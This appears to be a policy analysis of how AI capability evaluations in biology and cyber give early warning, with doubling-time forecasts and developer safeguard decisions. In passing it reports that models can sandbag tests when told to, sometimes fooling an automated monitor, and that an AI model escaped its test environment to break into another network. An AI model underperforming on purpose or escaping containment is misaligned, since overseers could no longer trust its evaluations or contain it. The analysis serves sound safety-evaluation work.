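At low marks, biology and cyber have similar lags of roughly one to two years. This similarity is weaker evidence of a general rule than it seems, because the lags in the table may not all be independent. Most start with models from 2023 or early 2024 and end after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, so one change in how companies trained models may have ended several of them at about the same time.

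The order in which models passed the tests has been more regular than the time between passes. Models outperformed AISI's experts first on biology questions, then on troubleshooting from text, and then on troubleshooting from images. They solved expert-level capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges before taking over a weakly defended network, and took over that network before a hardened one. Evaluators can use this order to decide which test to prepare next, but they can't use it to predict how many months they have to prepare it.

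### The pace of progress keeps changing

In cyber, forecasters can also track models' time horizons, the length of task they can complete. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert that long. The doubling time is how long it takes for the best models' time horizon to double.

AISI reports that the best models' horizon at a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. Two other studies used the same method. Peters (2025), a software engineer working alone, ran models on five sets of tasks, ranging from half-second commands to *Cybench*'s 25-hour challenge. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used 291 tasks and worked with ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six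 months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | Period of the trend | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | 2019 to mid-2025 | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | From early 2023 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | From late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | From 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | From 2024 | 5.7 months |

The estimates for recent years are fairly close. When AISI recalculated its February figure without any one model, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks over the same period.

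This agreement didn't make the trend reliable. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out two months after AISI's February estimate, and both far exceeded it. The studies had tested many of the same models, so they could agree about past progress and still all be wrong about the next release. Thesis9 reports that by December, AISI had raised its forecasts several times that year and saw no sign of a slowdown. When forecasts keep coming in too low, forecasters should raise the next one, though past errors don't show by how much.

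The studies disagree more about the length of the tasks models could already complete. In mid-2025, Peters estimated a 50% horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of AISI's figure. A tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at Peters's rate. Peters limited agents to 15 or 25 actions per task and gave them one attempt. Many of the task times were also AI-assisted estimates anchored on the fastest human teams in *Cybench*'s competitions, so tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary expert. Two forecasters who agreed on the doubling time could therefore still differ by more than a year about when models would reach a given horizon.

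On Epoch AI's cyber index, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, which are large leads compared with the lags. Both models came out in the same month, and both took over The Last Ones. If both had arrived on trend, GPT-5.5 would have come first, and the first takeover would probably have happened about three months later. The lag from the first expert CTF could then have been as long as 15 months instead of 12.

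A result can also go out of date when a model changes but keeps its name. Epoch AI's figure is for the version of Mythos Preview that selected organisations received in April. An earlier version was about level with GPT-5.5, and some people who doubted that Mythos Preview was a big advance had used that version's scores in their comparisons.

### A projection that missed by almost two years

Suppose that in late September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, a forecaster had wanted to know when a model would complete a 20-hour cyber task. If the time horizon is *H*₁ now and doubles every *d* months, the wait until it reaches *H*₂ is

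$$\text{wait} = d \times \log_2\frac{H_2}{H_1}$$

Going from 16 minutes to 20 hours is a 75-fold increase, or about 6.2 doublings. If each doubling took 8 months, the increase would take 50 months, until late 2029. At 4.7 months per doubling, it would take 29 months, until early 2028. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour range, in April 2026, about six months after Sonnet 4.5's release and almost two years earlier than even the faster projection.

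The comparison is rough, partly because it mixes different success rates. The 16-minute figure requires success 80% of the time, but Mythos Preview took over the range in only three of ten attempts. A model can succeed three times in ten at much longer tasks than it can complete reliably. If we assume that a model's 50% horizon is four times its 80% horizon and that success falls along a logistic curve, its 30% horizon is about nine times its 80% horizon, which accounts for 3.2 of the 6.2 doublings.

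The token budgets also differed. AISI limits its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over time, but it allowed 100 million on the range. In Lyptus Research's tests, raising the budget from two million to ten million tokens lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That gain equals ten months of progress at the rate Lyptus Research found. If every fivefold increase helped as much, going from 2.5 million to 100 million tokens would double the horizon about four times.

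Together, these two corrections come to more than seven doublings, which is too many. They imply that Sonnet 4.5 could already have taken over the range in some attempts, but in AISI's tests it stalled early in the attack. Older models gain less from extra tokens than newer ones do, and a network attack is a different kind of task from the self-contained problems in AISI's time-horizon tests. AISI also doesn't count Sonnet 4.5 among the leading cyber models of its time, so a forecaster who started from the strongest model would have predicted an earlier date.

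A comparison within AISI's time-horizon tests avoids most of these problems. At 4.7 months per doubling, a 16-minute horizon in September 2025 would have grown to less than an hour by May 2026. That month, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had a perfect score on its six longest tasks, each at least eight hours long, within the same token limit. If this means that the model's 80% horizon was at least eight hours, it made about 23 months of projected progress in less than eight months. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI has few human completion times for them, but progress was clearly faster than projected even with the token limit unchanged.

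Starting later and matching the conditions more closely produces a much better projection. GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 10.5 hours with ten million tokens. Reaching twenty hours would take another 0.9 doublings, so Lyptus Research's doubling time of 5.7 months gives a date of July 2026, about three months too late. With the two-million-token result, the same calculation gives May 2027. However, a forecast made that close to the event leaves little time to act, and the right token budget is clear only in hindsight.

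### Four conditions for a useful warning

A test result is a useful warning if it comes before the danger, leaves enough time to respond, gives about the same amount of notice each time, and still distinguishes the strongest models when people need it to. None of the three main kinds of written test and puzzle meets all four conditions.

| Condition | Hazardous-knowledge sets | Written troubleshooting | CTFs |
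|---|---|---|---|
| Comes before the danger | At low marks, but not at saturation | Probably | Yes, perhaps by only a few months |
| Leaves time to respond | Often a year or more from a low mark | Unclear | A year at most from the first expert success |
| Gives consistent notice | No | Too few results to tell | No |
| Separates the strongest models | Barely | Mostly | No longer |

The dates of actual cyber attacks show roughly when the danger arrived, so they are a useful check on the tests. Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 that attackers had used AI for almost all of the work in a large espionage campaign, according to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). In July 2026, an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network. Booz Allen is a consultancy that wants the US to invest faster in AI for cyber attack and defence, so it has a reason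 to stress these cases. People can also still make the critical decisions in such attacks.

GPT-4's score of 55% on WMDP came at least 18 months before the espionage report, and the first success on an expert CTF came at most about seven months before it. The first takeover of The Last Ones and the first published WMDP cyber score near the ceiling came in the same month, about five months after the report, too late to warn of this campaign.

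Biology offers no such check, since nobody has reported a catastrophe caused by a model's advice. Models' high scores on WMDP and text troubleshooting in 2024 may be early warnings, or they may be weak evidence of what a beginner can do in a lab with a model's help. Nobody will be able to tell which is true until a catastrophe occurs or a better lab trial settles the question.

The amount of warning needed depends on the response. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, and Active Site's lab trial took more than a year to set up. A lag of six months therefore leaves no time to commission a new bench trial and act on its results. Safeguards can improve faster. AISI's testers needed ten minutes to get around the biological safeguards of one leading model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The comparison involves only two systems, but it suggests that six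 months is enough for a real improvement if a developer has already started work.

Open-weight models were only 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in July 2026, which gives defenders another deadline. AISI treats this period as time to prepare, when defenders can use the strongest models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. A company that reviews its security once a year could miss the whole period. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports that the cyber security agencies of the UK, US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in "months, not years".

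Written troubleshooting tests are best at distinguishing strong models. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from 52% to about 61% during 2026, while WMDP's biology scores stayed near 91%. But the amount of warning these tests give varies. Models surpassed AISI's experts on text troubleshooting about a year before they did so on images, and at least 15 months before they could design a whole plasmid. For the simpler design task in *ABC-Bench*, the delay was at most a year.

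CTFs are now much less useful for telling models apart. Armadin, a company that uses AI agents to test clients' security, had decided by the last quarter of 2025 that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated", according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. Armadin had given its agents extra training and help from human experts, so ordinary models may not have saturated the benchmarks by then. By spring 2026, saturation was clearly a problem for leading models too. Epoch AI found that on many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, scores were too close to the maximum to show how much better Mythos Preview was at writing exploits. Newer tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, did show the difference.

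Saturation matters less if a test is used only to decide when to start building the next one. A capture-the-flag (CTF) set can no longer rank the leading models once they score 95%, but it was still useful if evaluators started building cyber ranges when the score was 20%. A low threshold is best for this purpose, and it also gives the longest notice.

Any of these tests could also give its warning late if a model scores low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool an automated monitor, but as of its December 2025 report it had not caught any doing so unprompted. Starting with easy tests relies on low scores being reassuring, which they would no longer be if models were found to sandbag unprompted.

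### What developers acted on

Developers have had to decide when to add safeguards without knowing of a reliable lag between knowledge scores and the ability to carry out tasks. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which requires stronger protection against theft of the model and filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it hadn't established that the model needed these safeguards. It added them because the model's knowledge and abilities had improved so much that it could no longer clearly rule out the risk, which it had done for every earlier model. The evidence included an uplift trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet.

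In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In July, it treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use a computer, as "High" in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards. It said this was a precaution, as it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In this case, written tests provided five months of usable notice, although OpenAI chose both the tests and the date of its decision.

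Both companies therefore took precautions because of written work and doubt about what it meant, without a laboratory demonstration. Active Site's trial that summer found no significant benefit for beginners, but it couldn't rule out a doubling of their success. The trial therefore doesn't show that the precautions were unnecessary, though they may have been early.

The cyber decisions came later and relied more on evidence that models could carry out the tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, again because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme offering up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic cited a leap in the model's ability to find flaws and work out how to exploit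 them.

By November, OpenAI had gone further and rated both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" in cybersecurity. AISI's Zero Energy results support the rating for GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber requests. Approved security users can apply for a version that refuses less, and OpenAI continues to monitor that version.

Project Glasswing suggests that a developer can give defenders some of the warning that tests fail to provide. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious software flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI cautions that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much money looking. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in the curl library, one of the most heavily checked codebases. Defenders still learned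 of many flaws before the model was widely available, but such a head start can last only until open-weight models catch up.

### False alarms and late alarms

Whether a noisy warning is worth acting on depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *C* be the cost of acting when no danger was coming, *L* the extra loss from acting too late, and *p* the probability that the danger will arrive before the next chance to decide. Acting now has the lower expected cost when

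$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If a late response would be 99 times as bad as an unnecessary one, it makes sense to act at a probability of 1%, but if it would be only four times as bad, the threshold rises to 20%. The formula ignores partial measures, but it explains why two people can read the same test scores and disagree about what to do.

People who favour acting early can point out that some mistakes are irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, remove the safeguards and run it where no one can monitor it. A pandemic or a large intrusion would be just as hard to undo. Cyber forecasts have also mostly erred by expecting models to arrive later than they did. On Zero Energy, waiting for partial success before acting would have given no warning.

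The argument for waiting is that false alarms also do harm, including to safety. Cyber skills help defenders as well as attackers. In April 2026, a company outside Project Glasswing couldn't use Mythos Preview to check its own code, even though it might have faced attackers using other models. Safeguards meant to stop misuse also block requests from biologists who study vaccines. Sceptics of Anthropic's decision to restrict the model noted that GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch. Their argument is weaker than it seems, because some of the tests were nearly saturated and some of the scores came from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Even so, a restriction can lose support when the predicted harm doesn't appear.

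A warning that is always on also stops affecting decisions. Leading models have scored above the human baseline on WMDP's biology questions since at least March 2024. If that alone justified emergency measures, those measures would have been in force for more than two and a half years, and the warning would not distinguish each new model from the last.

An early and uncertain signal in biology, such as expert-level troubleshooting, is probably a better reason for restrictions than a good CTF score is in cyber. AISI notes that safeguards cause fewer problems for ordinary users when few harmless tasks resemble the misuse, which is truer of biological weapons than of hacking. The worst outcomes in biology are also harder to contain, since nobody can recall a virus the way a company can patch software. In cyber, broad restrictions also slow down defenders, so the case for limited release, which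 gives defenders the model first, is stronger.

An evaluator needs much less certainty to justify a low-cost response. When a model first scores well above chance on a question set, the evaluator can start building the next execution test, run older models on it and raise the token budget. If the warning turns out to be false, the evaluator has spent some money on a test that will probably be useful later.
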